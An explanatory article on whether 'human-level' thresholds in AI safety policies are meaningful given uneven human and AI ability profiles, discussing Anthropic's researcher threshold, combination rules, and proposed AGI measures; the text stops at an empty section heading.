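# Uneven human abilities and "human-level" thresholds for AI

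## What a human-level threshold is

A human-level threshold is a rule for artificial intelligence (AI) that takes effect when a system becomes as good as people at something. "People" may mean adults in general, specialists in one field or the staff of a single company. The rule may require a developer to guard the system more closely, justify its release or stop training. Such rules appear in companies' safety policies, laws and contracts. The comparison with people remains popular. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, calls for limits on how capable AI becomes "relative to people". Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that, under the proposal, developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

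However, a person's abilities are uneven. A gifted programmer may be bad at writing and worse at planning, and a specialist may know little outside their field. It is therefore disputed whether "human-level" refers to any single level of ability.

For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company, which develops the Claude models, to two duties once a model could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Anthropic would have to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft by criminals and other non-state attackers, and make a written case that it had reduced the risks from models pursuing goals their makers did not intend. Anthropic has since replaced the wording, and according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it declared in November 2026 that it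 had met the new threshold.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a document describing the model and its tests, identifies the researcher in the 2025 wording by grade, as an "L4". This leaves open whether the model must match the weakest L4, a typical one, or the best that different L4s can do between them. On which parts of the work count, the October 2024 version of the policy referred to "performance on representative tasks", a phrase quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* but absent from the 2025 text. The system card explains that doing most of a junior researcher's short tasks would fall well short of the threshold, which required competence over long stretches of work.

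Anthropic also asked sixteen of its technical staff whether better tools and software around the model could turn it into a drop-in replacement for an L4 within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic followed up with the five who had not said "unlikely" and reports that they had either been judging "an easier or different threshold" or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. So even people who worked alongside such researchers did not all interpret a one-sentence description of the job in the same way.

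### The if-then logic

A *capability threshold* is a stated level of AI ability at which some action, such as stronger safeguards, is required. A *trigger* is the condition in a policy, law or contract that sets off a duty when it is met. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a promise to act once a threshold is reached an "if-then commitment". For example, a developer might promise to add security, limits on use and monitoring if tests find that a model can meaningfully help novices to make and use biological or chemical weapons. Such commitments are appealing because the developer only has to recognise the dangerous ability, and nobody has to predict when it will arrive.

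Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the company first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had examined fully. A model qualified if it had a fourfold gain in "effective compute", which counts better methods as if they were extra computing power, or six months of accumulated improvements made after the initial training. A model that met either condition got a comprehensive assessment, in which staff mapped how someone could use it to do serious harm, tested it with its safety training removed, tried to draw out its best performance, and estimated how far its scores would rise before the next round of testing.

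Then came the comparison with the threshold, which fell to the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer. The burden of proof favoured caution. Unless Anthropic could show that the model was well below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Crossing meant stronger safeguards, or stopgaps giving the same assurance. Failing both, the company had to withdraw the model from use or delete its weights, and to pause the training of any model at least as capable until the required security was in place. (The February 2026 revision dropped the commitment to pause, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.)

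The whole procedure depends on the comparison in the middle, and Anthropic kept a good deal of discretion over it. Under a footnote to the 2025 policy, the company would follow the judgment of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive where the wording was unintentionally ambiguous. Williams and Freund add an argument that Anthropic itself made for the later revision, that the company had an incentive not to declare a high threshold reached because doing so would bring very burdensome duties. That incentive makes loose wording more worrying, since the company also interprets it.

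### Three choices behind every human-level claim

Suppose three people take four mental tests, each scaled so that a large group of adults averages 50 points.

| | Coding | Writing | Designing experiments | Planning a week's work | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70 | 40 | 55 | 45 | 52.5 |
| Ben | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Chloe | 40 | 65 | 45 | 60 | 52.5 |

Each row is an *ability profile*, a list of one person's or system's scores across several abilities. Ben's profile is flat, while Ana's and Chloe's are *uneven*. People usually call an AI system's uneven profile "jagged". The large group of adults is the *reference group*, whose performance defines the standard, and their measured performance on the tasks is the *human baseline*.

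The *standard deviation* (SD) is the usual measure of how far scores spread around their average. If the SD is 10 points on all four tests, Ana's 70 in coding is two SDs above the average. If the scores also follow a bell curve, she is at about the 98th *percentile* in coding, meaning she outscores about 98% of the group. Her 40 in writing puts her at about the 16th percentile.

*Correlation* measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from +1 (in perfect step) through 0 (no linear relation) to −1 (in perfect opposition). In the table, the better coders are the worse writers, and the correlation between coding and writing scores is about −0.95. Three people are far too few to draw conclusions from. In real populations, scores on different mental tests tend to correlate positively, but loosely enough that people can still have uneven profiles.

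An AI system might score 75 in coding, 70 in writing, 50 in designing experiments and 35 in planning. Deciding whether it is human-level requires three choices.

Anyone who sets a human-level threshold has to specify which people the system is compared with. The system's coding score is above the 99th percentile for adults in general but ordinary among professional programmers who average 75 on the same test. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* has a category for AI that performs tasks at "average human level", while Anthropic chose junior researchers at one unusually selective company as its comparison group. A system could meet one of these standards years before the other.

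Defining a human-level threshold also requires choosing which tasks count. Without planning, the invented system is at or above the adult average on every task. The research group AI Impacts (2014) notes that hardly anybody requires a machine to look human, that many people have economically valuable skills in mind, and that some care only about a narrower set, such as the skills of AI research. Requiring every valuable skill would set the bar oddly high. For example, AI can never entirely replace human waiters if a few diners insist on them, but that exception has no important consequences.

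The last choice is the *combination rule*, which turns several scores into one verdict. If the rule compares averages, the system (57.5) beats Ana, Ben and Chloe. If it requires at least 50 on every test, the system fails on planning, Ana and Chloe also fail, and only Ben, who doesn't excel at any of them, counts as human-level. A third rule takes the best score in each column to form a *composite human* with 70, 65, 55 and 60. No single person need meet this standard, and here neither the system nor any of the three people does. The essay *taboo human level intelligence* makes the general point that no human has human-level intelligence if the term means being best at everything.

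Grace (2015) observed in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* that an AI's skills may develop at different rates, so that by the time the slowest one reaches human level, the others are far beyond it. Her example was arithmetic, where machines had long been ahead. The first system to match humans on every skill would therefore be what most people call superhuman. This makes parity on every skill an awkward threshold for a safety rule, because the duty would begin only when the system's weakest skill caught up.

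Claude Opus 4.6 had this kind of jagged profile. According to Anthropic's system card, the model sped up one piece of machine-learning code 427-fold when run in an experimental software framework, and a 300-fold gain was supposed to represent 40 hours of expert work. But it solved an average of 21.24 of 45 hard software problems, just under the pass mark of 22.5, in a test for a *lower* checkpoint. Staff also found it weak at managing a week-long task on its own. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the researcher threshold. That conclusion is defensible because "fully automate" works much like a rule that the weakest necessary skill decides the result. Averaging the model's skills would have more readily supported the opposite conclusion.

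### Four different complaints

Critics of human-level thresholds often run together four complaints that call for different remedies.

A threshold may be *vague*, with no sharp line between the cases that meet it and those that do not. AI Impacts imagines an AI that replaces all hairdressers while giving slightly worse haircuts very cheaply, and asks where the line for reproducing human work would then lie. The usual solution is to stipulate a number. Anthropic chose a somewhat arbitrary one for its next threshold up, a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Its 2025 policy defined this as two years' worth of average progress in a single year. Anthropic put the average at roughly a 35-fold gain in effective compute per year, so two years' worth is 35 × 35, or about a thousandfold.

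An *ambiguous* threshold has two or more distinct meanings, each of which may be precise. Grace points out that "human-level AI" can mean a machine that does what a human does at any cost, or one that does it for a human's wage, and that the first might arrive years before the second. Testing can't settle which meaning a rule uses, so its drafters have to choose one.

A clear threshold may still be *unmeasurable*, because nobody has a test that shows whether a system has reached it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a sensible standard, which is that several evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict. Anthropic's staff survey did poorly by that measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the survey in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The lowest probability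 respondents could choose was "unlikely", defined as below 50 per cent, so the survey could not distinguish an estimate of 49 per cent from one of zero. METR also objected to the small sample, doubted that people accurately judge AI's effect on their own work, and reported that one of the five staff members whom Anthropic questioned again never directly answered the question. METR still agreed that the risk from the model was very low, but it relied on other evidence.

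These labels matter because people misapply them. In explaining why it rewrote its policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected, because the science of evaluation could not establish whether models had passed them. Defining the levels more clearly would not have solved this measurement problem on its own.

Finally, a threshold can be clear and measurable but irrelevant to danger. A rule that took effect when a system beat the median adult at chess would be easy to apply but would not protect anyone. The researcher threshold has a subtler problem, which is that the danger could arrive before AI reaches it. METR argued that if AI did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, while humans only chose the direction of research, progress could speed up enormously even if no one's job were fully automated.

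### Where the disagreement lies

One response is that "human-level" has no fixed meaning, because whether an AI qualifies depends on which people it is compared with, which tasks are used and how the results are combined, and the phrase specifies none of these. On this view, if a rule takes effect when AI becomes "human-level", whoever interprets the phrase decides when the rule applies.

Others think researchers can give the threshold meaning by picking a reference group, testing enough of its members under fair conditions, and reporting where the system falls among them. If abilities are uneven, they would measure more skills rather than abandon the comparison.

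Still others want rules to depend on how dangerous a system is rather than whether it matches people. A system may be able to do great harm while lagging behind people in many respects, or may surpass them in many respects without threatening anyone.

Much of this dispute depends on facts. If people's abilities are strongly correlated, a single average loses little information and the case for measurement is strong. But if even experts are strong in only some areas, "expert-level" may describe nobody. Measurement also needs sound baselines, which depend on whom AI test makers recruit and how hard those people try. The wording of real triggers matters too, because the charge that a threshold is empty applies most to rules that refer to human ability in general, and less to rules that name a job or a specific kind of help to a weapon-maker.

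In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose basing thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons on expected harm instead of a human standard. They calculate expected harm as the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage from a success. But when they applied this formula to biological weapons, they found the evidence too limited to support a number.

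## The view that "human-level" has no fixed content

Some critics of human-level thresholds think there is no human level, so better drafting cannot fix the thresholds and no test could show that a system has reached them. Most of them make this argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. They argue that people differ too much to serve as a standard, and that one number cannot describe a person or machine with many separate abilities.

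### People as a standard

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that the sentence "this system performs at the level of a human" has no definite reference point. People vary with upbringing, culture, education and access to tools. The choice of tasks, the rule for combining them, and the time and equipment allowed to each side are also open. Majumdar adds that even an agreed representative person would not be a model of general ability, since people are adapted to a narrow range of tasks and fail at large sums that are trivial for a machine. Majumdar concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a "sociological comparison" and cannot define anything.

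Majumdar instead defines AGI relative to four choices, written AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B). Whether system A counts as AGI depends on the set of tasks T, the weight μ given to each task, the scoring method Π, and the budget B of computing power, time and tools. One condition, breadth, requires the system to reach the pass mark with probability at least 1 − δ on a task drawn at random, with heavier tasks more likely to be drawn. Here δ is the allowed failure rate.

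Majumdar then proves that the same system can qualify under one set of weights and fail under another. The proof uses a system that scores higher on one task than on another, with the pass mark set between the two scores. The system passes if all the weight is on the first task and fails if it is all on the second.

Majumdar also concludes that arbitrarily small changes in the weights can overturn a verdict, but the proof supports this only when the system was barely passing. The proof works by moving more than δ of the weight onto a task that the system fails. If the definition allows failure on 10 per cent of tasks and the system has been passing everything, a critic must move more than 10 per cent of the weight to overturn the verdict.

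In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) write, "Human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way." Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever. They argue that he is good at chess only by human standards, because it is not particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better than he does. They say that evolution fitted people to a limited set of tasks, and that people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that the brain is general in the way a computer is, since it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have little of any of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems.

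The psychologist Alison Gopnik holds a similar view in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*: "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." Gopnik's reason is that abilities can conflict. Young children learn fast and flexibly, and for related reasons they are poor long-term planners.

The reply to Hassabis and Musk seems right, but the chess example is a stronger objection to the word "general" than to human-level thresholds. Anyone who says Carlsen is good by human standards must know what those standards are in chess, and chess players know them very well. Goldfeder and colleagues also define their preferred goal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", partly as the ability to learn to exceed people at anything important that people can do. That definition still requires a comparison with people and a list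 of what is important.

### Strange and jagged intelligence

Building on work by the philosopher Susan Schneider, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, criticize what they call the linear model, in which AI progresses along a single scale from narrow systems through human level to superintelligence. They call human-level intelligence a "shifting, vague, and arguably unprincipled standard". It shifts because people stop treating a skill as a mark of intelligence once machines have it, as happened with chess. It is arguably unprincipled because apes presumably have general intelligence too, yet nobody uses them as the standard.

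Chilson and Schwitzgebel's charge of vagueness matters most for thresholds. One could list every kind of mental task, weight each one, score a system on all of them and combine the scores into a single number, such as 3.56, perhaps with a penalty for gross incompetence at something important. They hold that another scoring model, about as plausible, will always give a very different answer.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines strengths and weaknesses in ways that people rarely do. Schneider uses the term "savant systems" for AI that far exceeds people in some respects and falls well below them in others. She argues that AI could become superintelligent without first behaving like a normal person, and that anyone waiting for that stage may be caught off guard. Her view still allows for an overall human level that AI could reach with a different mix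 of abilities, much as hikers can reach the three-quarters mark on a mountain by different paths. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and deny that intelligence has any well-defined summit or three-quarters mark.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives a more practical reason for doubt in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026). If a person is good at one kind of problem, you can often predict that they will be good at similar ones, but you can't do this with AI. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems, such as a remark that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. The details didn't change the answers, but every model tested did substantially worse. Mitchell adds that tests written for people rest on assumptions about people, such as that the candidate has not memorised large parts of the internet. A person and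 an AI system with the same bar exam score may therefore differ greatly in what else they can do.

Examples of specific AI failures quickly go out of date. The forum post *Let’s stop making “Intelligence scale” graphs with humans and AI* criticized Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for producing 401 words when asked for exactly 269. A commenter then reported that a newer model had got it right. But the argument only requires that some gaps exist whenever someone applies the threshold, even if no particular gap lasts.

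### When profiles cross

If a system does at least as well as a person on every test in a set and better on at least one, it is better overall, however much each ability matters. Philosophers call this the Strong Pareto principle. Hedden and Muñoz's *Dimensions of Value* treats it as the starting point for any systematic account of what makes one thing better than another overall.

If the system leads on some tests and trails on others, the two profiles *cross*. The scores alone then don't determine a ranking, and somebody has to decide how much each ability counts. Economists face the same problem when they measure wellbeing. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre gives the example of one person with an income of 50,000 and a health score of 70, and another with an income of 40,000 and a health score of 100. Which of them is better off depends on the relative importance of money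 and health.

Suppose a system is 2 SDs above the adult average in coding and 1 SD below it in planning, and a person is exactly average at both.

| Combination rule | System | Person | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = +0.5 | 0 | System |
| Coding 0.2, planning 0.8 | 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.4 | 0 | Person |
| Lowest score decides | −1 | 0 | Person |

If coding gets weight w and planning gets the rest, the system's score is 2w − (1 − w), or 3w − 1, which is above zero when w is more than a third. So if two people average the scores and disagree about whether the system has overtaken the person, they disagree about whether coding deserves more than a third of the weight, and further testing of the system can't settle that.

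Crossing also becomes more common as the list of abilities grows. If abilities were unrelated, the chance that one of two profiles picked at random from the same population would lead on all n abilities would be 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. That is one in two for two abilities and about one in 500 for ten. Human abilities are correlated, so the actual chance is higher.

### Incoherent, or only unsettled?

Critics sometimes write as though crossing profiles made "human-level" meaningless. The same question arises for many ordinary words that depend on several things at once, such as "healthy" and "athletic". In *Multidimensional Adjectives*, D'Ambrosio and Hedden ask how many ways of combining those things are acceptable in a given context. If there are none, the word is incoherent. If there is exactly one, comparisons such as "healthier" are sharp, and if there are several, they are vague.

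The case for incoherence comes from voting theory, with each ability playing the part of a voter who ranks the candidates. Say that three systems finish in the order A, B, C in coding, B, C, A in writing and C, A, B in planning. A beats B on two abilities out of three, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so a majority of abilities puts no system on top. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble goes well beyond majority counting. Suppose testers know only the order on each ability, and there are at least three candidates. No method can then turn every possible set of orders into one complete and consistent ranking while meeting three mild conditions:

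- a candidate ahead on every ability comes out ahead overall;
- the ranking of two candidates depends only on how those two did;
- no single ability always decides the result.

However, test scores show the size of gaps as well as the order. If an evaluator can compare a one-SD gap in coding with a one-SD gap in planning, weighted averages meet all of Arrow's conditions. D'Ambrosio and Hedden therefore think that few such words are incoherent, but that most are vague because many different weightings remain acceptable. How to compare the gaps is still a choice, though, because an SD measures how unusual a score is among people, not how much it matters.

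A vague word can still have meaning and clear cases. *Vagueness* (Varzi 2003) gives the example of baldness. Picasso is clearly bald, the Count of Monte Cristo clearly isn't, and some people are borderline. "Healthier" works the same way. D'Ambrosio and Hedden imagine Bill, who has great muscles and joints but a mediocre heart, and a series of possible Suzys. Every Suzy has somewhat worse muscles and joints than Bill, but her heart improves a little at each step, from worse than his to much better. The first Suzy is clearly less healthy than Bill and the last is at least as healthy as he is, but nobody can say exactly where the change comes. The last Suzy still has worse muscles and joints than Bill, so being better in some respects and worse in others does not by itself rule out an overall comparison.

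The need to choose weights doesn't show that "human-level" has no fixed content, because some weightings are unreasonable. If everyone accepts that coding deserves between 0.4 and 0.6 of the weight, the system in the table scores between +0.2 and +0.8, which puts it ahead of the average person on every acceptable weighting. If the acceptable range runs from 0.2 to 0.8, the score runs from −0.4 to +1.4, and whether the system is ahead has no settled answer. Chilson and Schwitzgebel claim that an equally plausible rival model will *always* give a very different result, but this requires the range to be wide in every case, which they don't show.

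Philosophers disagree about how to describe the unsettled cases. On one view, neither party is better, but they aren't equal either. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023), in *The case for comparability*, reject this for all comparatives. They argue that if "healthier" applies to two people, then one is healthier or they are equally healthy. Two parties that are each better at some things would then have a ranking, though it might be indeterminate which ranking is correct. This makes little difference to a safety rule, because an official who knows that a system is above, below or level with the human standard, but has no way to say which, still can't tell whether a duty has begun.

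The argument therefore shows that "human-level" depends on a choice, which drafters can make. Majumdar's conclusion is close to this, since strong claims about AGI are "undefined" only until someone fills in the blanks. Filling them in takes more than a cut-off. D'Ambrosio and Hedden point out that a word like "healthy" can be vague both about how high the standard is and about how the parts combine. A drafter who writes "at or above the adult median" has said how high the standard is but not how different abilities combine.

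Ordinary usage gives little guidance on what "human-level" means. The linguist Galit Sassoon, whose work D'Ambrosio and Hedden discuss, suggests that "healthy" requires a passing mark on every dimension, "sick" requires only one thing to be wrong, and "intelligent" requires passing marks on some number of dimensions. Nothing in the phrase "human-level" shows which pattern it follows. When *taboo human level intelligence* asked people to drop the term, one commenter replied that it obviously meant the median or perhaps the mean person, and another that it meant anything from the 10th to the 100th percentile. The computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that no regulation could fit all the definitions of AGI, which is a good reason for a regulator to pick one and write it down.

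Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, choose a definite meaning for "human-level". They call the view that even people lack general intelligence "coherent and philosophically interesting", but set it aside as "too disconnected from most AI discourse". According to a summary by Johnson for the University of California, they use rising tiers of evidence. The lowest tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation, the next includes olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the top one is revolutionary scientific discovery. They find that the leading language models already meet the lower two. That finding depends on which tasks are in each tier. Someone who thought the second tier should include running a week-long project could disagree that the same models meet it.

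### Systems that are ahead on everything

The objection stops applying once a system leads on every ability. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), an April Fools' paper, makes this point by "proving" that machines can never be larger than people. One of its seven arguments is that "human-level largeness" is meaningless because it might refer to height, volume, weight, or the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height, and people vary on all of these. The premises are reasonable, but cargo ships are still larger than people by all of these measures.

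The joke is a weaker reply to people worried about borderline cases. The same paper mentions lamp posts as things that exceed human size "in narrow dimensions". A law on "machines larger than a human" would be unclear about lamp posts unless it specified height or girth. Present AI systems are similarly borderline, since they exceed human ability at some tasks but not others.

One of Majumdar's theorems shows that, for a fixed list of tasks, the lowest average that any choice of weights can produce equals the system's score on its weakest task. Majumdar concludes that there can be no standard independent of the weights. But the theorem also implies that if the weakest score meets the threshold, the average meets it under every weighting. For example, a system that scores +0.5 in coding and +0.1 in planning beats the average person however the two tasks are weighted. Majumdar objects to such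 worst-case standards because adding one hard task to the list can reverse the result. That is true, but a rule can prevent it by fixing the list in advance.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow that a superintelligence with no significant deficits would not be a savant system, but they expect people to keep some advantages for as long as AI is built differently from brains. A commenter on *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* expected AI to go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in under five years, in which case a single scale would do for the long view. The remaining exceptions matter less if scores are averaged than if the lowest score decides. If a system is 9 SDs ahead of people in coding and 1 SD behind in planning, a weighted average puts it ahead unless planning gets at least 90 per cent of the weight, while a minimum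 rule puts it behind. So the objection is strongest while AI has overtaken people at some things and not at others.

### Whether uneven people matter

The person in the worked example was average at both skills. The profiles crossed only because the system was uneven, and they would have crossed even if every human were equally good at everything. Mitchell's argument in The Yale Review relies on people being fairly consistent, because it contrasts AI with humans, in whom one skill often predicts another. Gopnik, like Goldfeder and colleagues, reaches conclusions similar to Mitchell's but stresses how specialised people are.

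People's uneven abilities add their own difficulty because the verdict depends on which person the system is compared with. The same system, at +2 in coding and −1 in planning, can be compared with three people who each average zero across the two skills.

| Person | Coding | Planning | When a weighted average puts the system ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-rounder | 0 | 0 | Coding weight above 1/3 |
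| Planner | −1 | +1 | Coding weight above 2/5 |
| Coder | +1.5 | −1.5 | Always |

Uneven human abilities can also cause crossing when the AI's abilities are even. A system at +0.5 on both skills is better than the planner at coding but worse at planning.

Comparing the system with the group's average on each skill removes this difficulty, because those averages are zero however uneven the individuals are. The only thing left to dispute is the weights. Human unevenness matters again when a rule requires the system to match an actual person, as Anthropic's did when it described a full replacement for a junior researcher, or to reach the human average on every skill, the test that Ana and Chloe failed.

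D'Ambrosio and Hedden remark that a person with extremely high verbal ability and extremely poor spatial reasoning is quite unlikely, so a way of combining the two into a judgment of "intelligent" need not cover that case. This may explain why the problem seems new. If so, people could call one another intelligent for a long time without deciding how much weight each ability gets, but they now have to decide for AI systems, whose profiles are often far more lopsided. How far people had avoided that decision depends on how closely human abilities correlate.

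## The view that human level can be fixed by measuring people

Several research groups accept that "human-level" means little until it is defined more precisely, and have tried to define it. Google DeepMind made an early attempt in 2023 with its *Levels of AGI* framework, which rates how well a system performs separately from how many kinds of task it can handle. As Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?*, the framework compares AI with skilled adults. "Competent AGI" beats half of them, "expert AGI" beats 90 per cent, and superintelligent AI beats them all, across "a wide range of non-physical tasks". Skilled adults are a sensible comparison for questions about work because, as Todd points out, employers rarely hire people at random.

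The framework put the leading language models at its lowest level, "emerging AGI", and a 2025 update left them there. The phrase "a wide range" doesn't specify how to combine results across tasks. If a system beat most skilled adults at 95 tasks and hardly any of them at five others, readers could reasonably disagree about whether it was competent. Later schemes are more exact about how to combine results.

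### A checklist for the educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range and the quality of its thinking. The paper takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which underlies most major intelligence tests. Psychologists built it from over a century of factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory has dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and a single general factor at the top.

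Hendrycks and colleagues score ten broad domains out of ten points each, so the total runs from 0 to 100 per cent. They divide each domain's points among narrower skills. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has four points for induction, two for deduction, two for understanding what other people believe, one for planning and one for working out an unstated rule from feedback. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored seven in this domain, losing two points on induction and one on unstated rules.

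An examiner reads the description of each skill, picks the best tests available at the time and judges whether the system has the skill. Because there is no fixed exam, it is harder for a company to train its model on the questions. But two examiners can award different scores, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
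| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storing new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieving it accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These scores date from October 2025, and GPT-5 is no longer among the leading models. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only these two scores. A month later, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither of them named a definition or a test. A published score for Astra would at least have given critics something to check the claim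 against.

A system counts as AGI only at 100 per cent, which requires every skill on the list. The weights given to the skills don't affect whether a system reaches 100, but they matter a lot for lower scores. Because the percentage is an average, a system could score 90 per cent with no ability to store memories, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that this kind of "amnesia" would severely limit it. They recommend publishing the whole profile as well as the total.

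The well-educated adult is also more an idea than a group that was tested. Hendrycks and colleagues chose skills that educated people often have, to avoid a composite of everything such people can do between them. But even if each skill is common among educated adults, few of them may have every one. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a score of 100 describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered all the skills, not simply someone with a degree.

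### Making weak areas count

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects to the average because it lets strength in one domain make up for failure in another. Fourati argues that minds and machines don't work this way, since poor working memory limits how well a person can reason, and the weakest part of an engineered system often limits the whole.

Fourati therefore replaces the ordinary average with a generalized mean:

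AGIₚ = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores in n domains, and the exponent p sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. For a system that scores 90 in one domain and 10 in another, p = 1 gives the ordinary average, 50, and p = −1 gives the harmonic mean, 18. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score, 10. The formula is undefined at p = 0, so Fourati uses the geometric mean there (the nth root of the product of the n scores), which is √(90 × 10) = 30. Fourati's main measure averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1.

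| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 27 | 58 |
| p = 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Average over p from −1 to 1 | 7 | 24 |

(Fourati's 58 for GPT-5 is one point above the total that Hendrycks and colleagues now give.)

The fall from 58 to 24 depends partly on how Fourati handles zeros. GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, and a geometric mean that includes a zero is always zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. The published geometric mean of 16 is consistent with using a millionth on a scale from 0 to 1. Fourati states the formula on a scale from 0 to 100, where a millionth would give about 10 and a floor of one point would give about 39. Fourati suggests thinking of the floor as the smallest competence a test can detect, but no test of memory is accurate to one part in a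 million.

The measure also strongly rewards improvement in the weakest area. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 for storing memories and is otherwise identical. This change would raise the ordinary average by only three points but the geometric mean from 16 to about 55. An increase that large is reasonable only if poor memory was limiting nearly everything else.

Fourati cites GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles, as evidence that the lower figures are more realistic. Two versions of the model scored about 10 and 18 per cent, which is closer to GPT-5's 24 than to its 58. This evidence is weak because the share of puzzles solved on one test and an average across ten domains aren't in the same units, so there is no reason to expect them to agree.

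Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that whether strengths should offset weaknesses depends on what the score is for. Letting them offset may be fine in a rough index of progress, but not when a law firm is choosing an AI research assistant, because a high score in mathematics doesn't make up for a citation that nobody can trace. If Reynolds is right, research on intelligence alone can't determine the correct value of p.

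### Percentiles from a tested sample

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue that existing schemes, including the checklist, lack robust comparisons with people. Their proposal, from Google DeepMind, would test people and machines on the same tasks, covering ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition.

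Researchers would first give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the answers can't have been in the system's training data, and an outside body should audit both the tasks and the results. A large sample of people would then do the same tasks with the same instructions, answer format and tools. Burnell and colleagues want the sample to represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly an American high-school diploma, because many real tasks need knowledge that people usually develop through schooling. Finally, the researchers would calculate the percentage of people in the sample that the system beats on each faculty.

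The result is ten percentiles with no overall score, but Burnell and colleagues describe three kinds of profile:

- A system below the median on any faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real tasks.
- A system above the median on all ten will probably do well in many real settings.
- A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample.

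The last two work like minimum rules, since one low faculty is enough to miss them.

Burnell and colleagues say that a system above every median can "match the cognitive capabilities of at least 50% of the human sample". This is true of each faculty separately, but the system may not match half the people on every faculty at once, because the half it beats at memory may not be the half it beats at reasoning. If those two abilities were unrelated, a system just above both medians would beat only about a quarter of people at both, and each further faculty would shrink that share.

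If a system scores at the 99th percentile on each of the ten faculties, at most 1 per cent of the sample does better on any one of them. At most 10 per cent can then do better on at least one, so the system matches or beats at least 90 per cent of the sample on all ten. A threshold set at a high percentile on every faculty can therefore show that a system is as good as most people on all of them, but a threshold set at the median cannot.

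So far this is only a plan. Burnell and colleagues illustrate it with invented systems, and they say there are large gaps in the available tests for four of the ten faculties (metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition). The problem of weights also arises again within each faculty. Memory, for example, includes knowing facts, recalling events, retaining skills and remembering to do something later. To give each person and system one memory score, researchers have to decide how much each of these counts. Burnell and colleagues suggest that a statistical model might do better than adding up the results.

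### Distance from the human average

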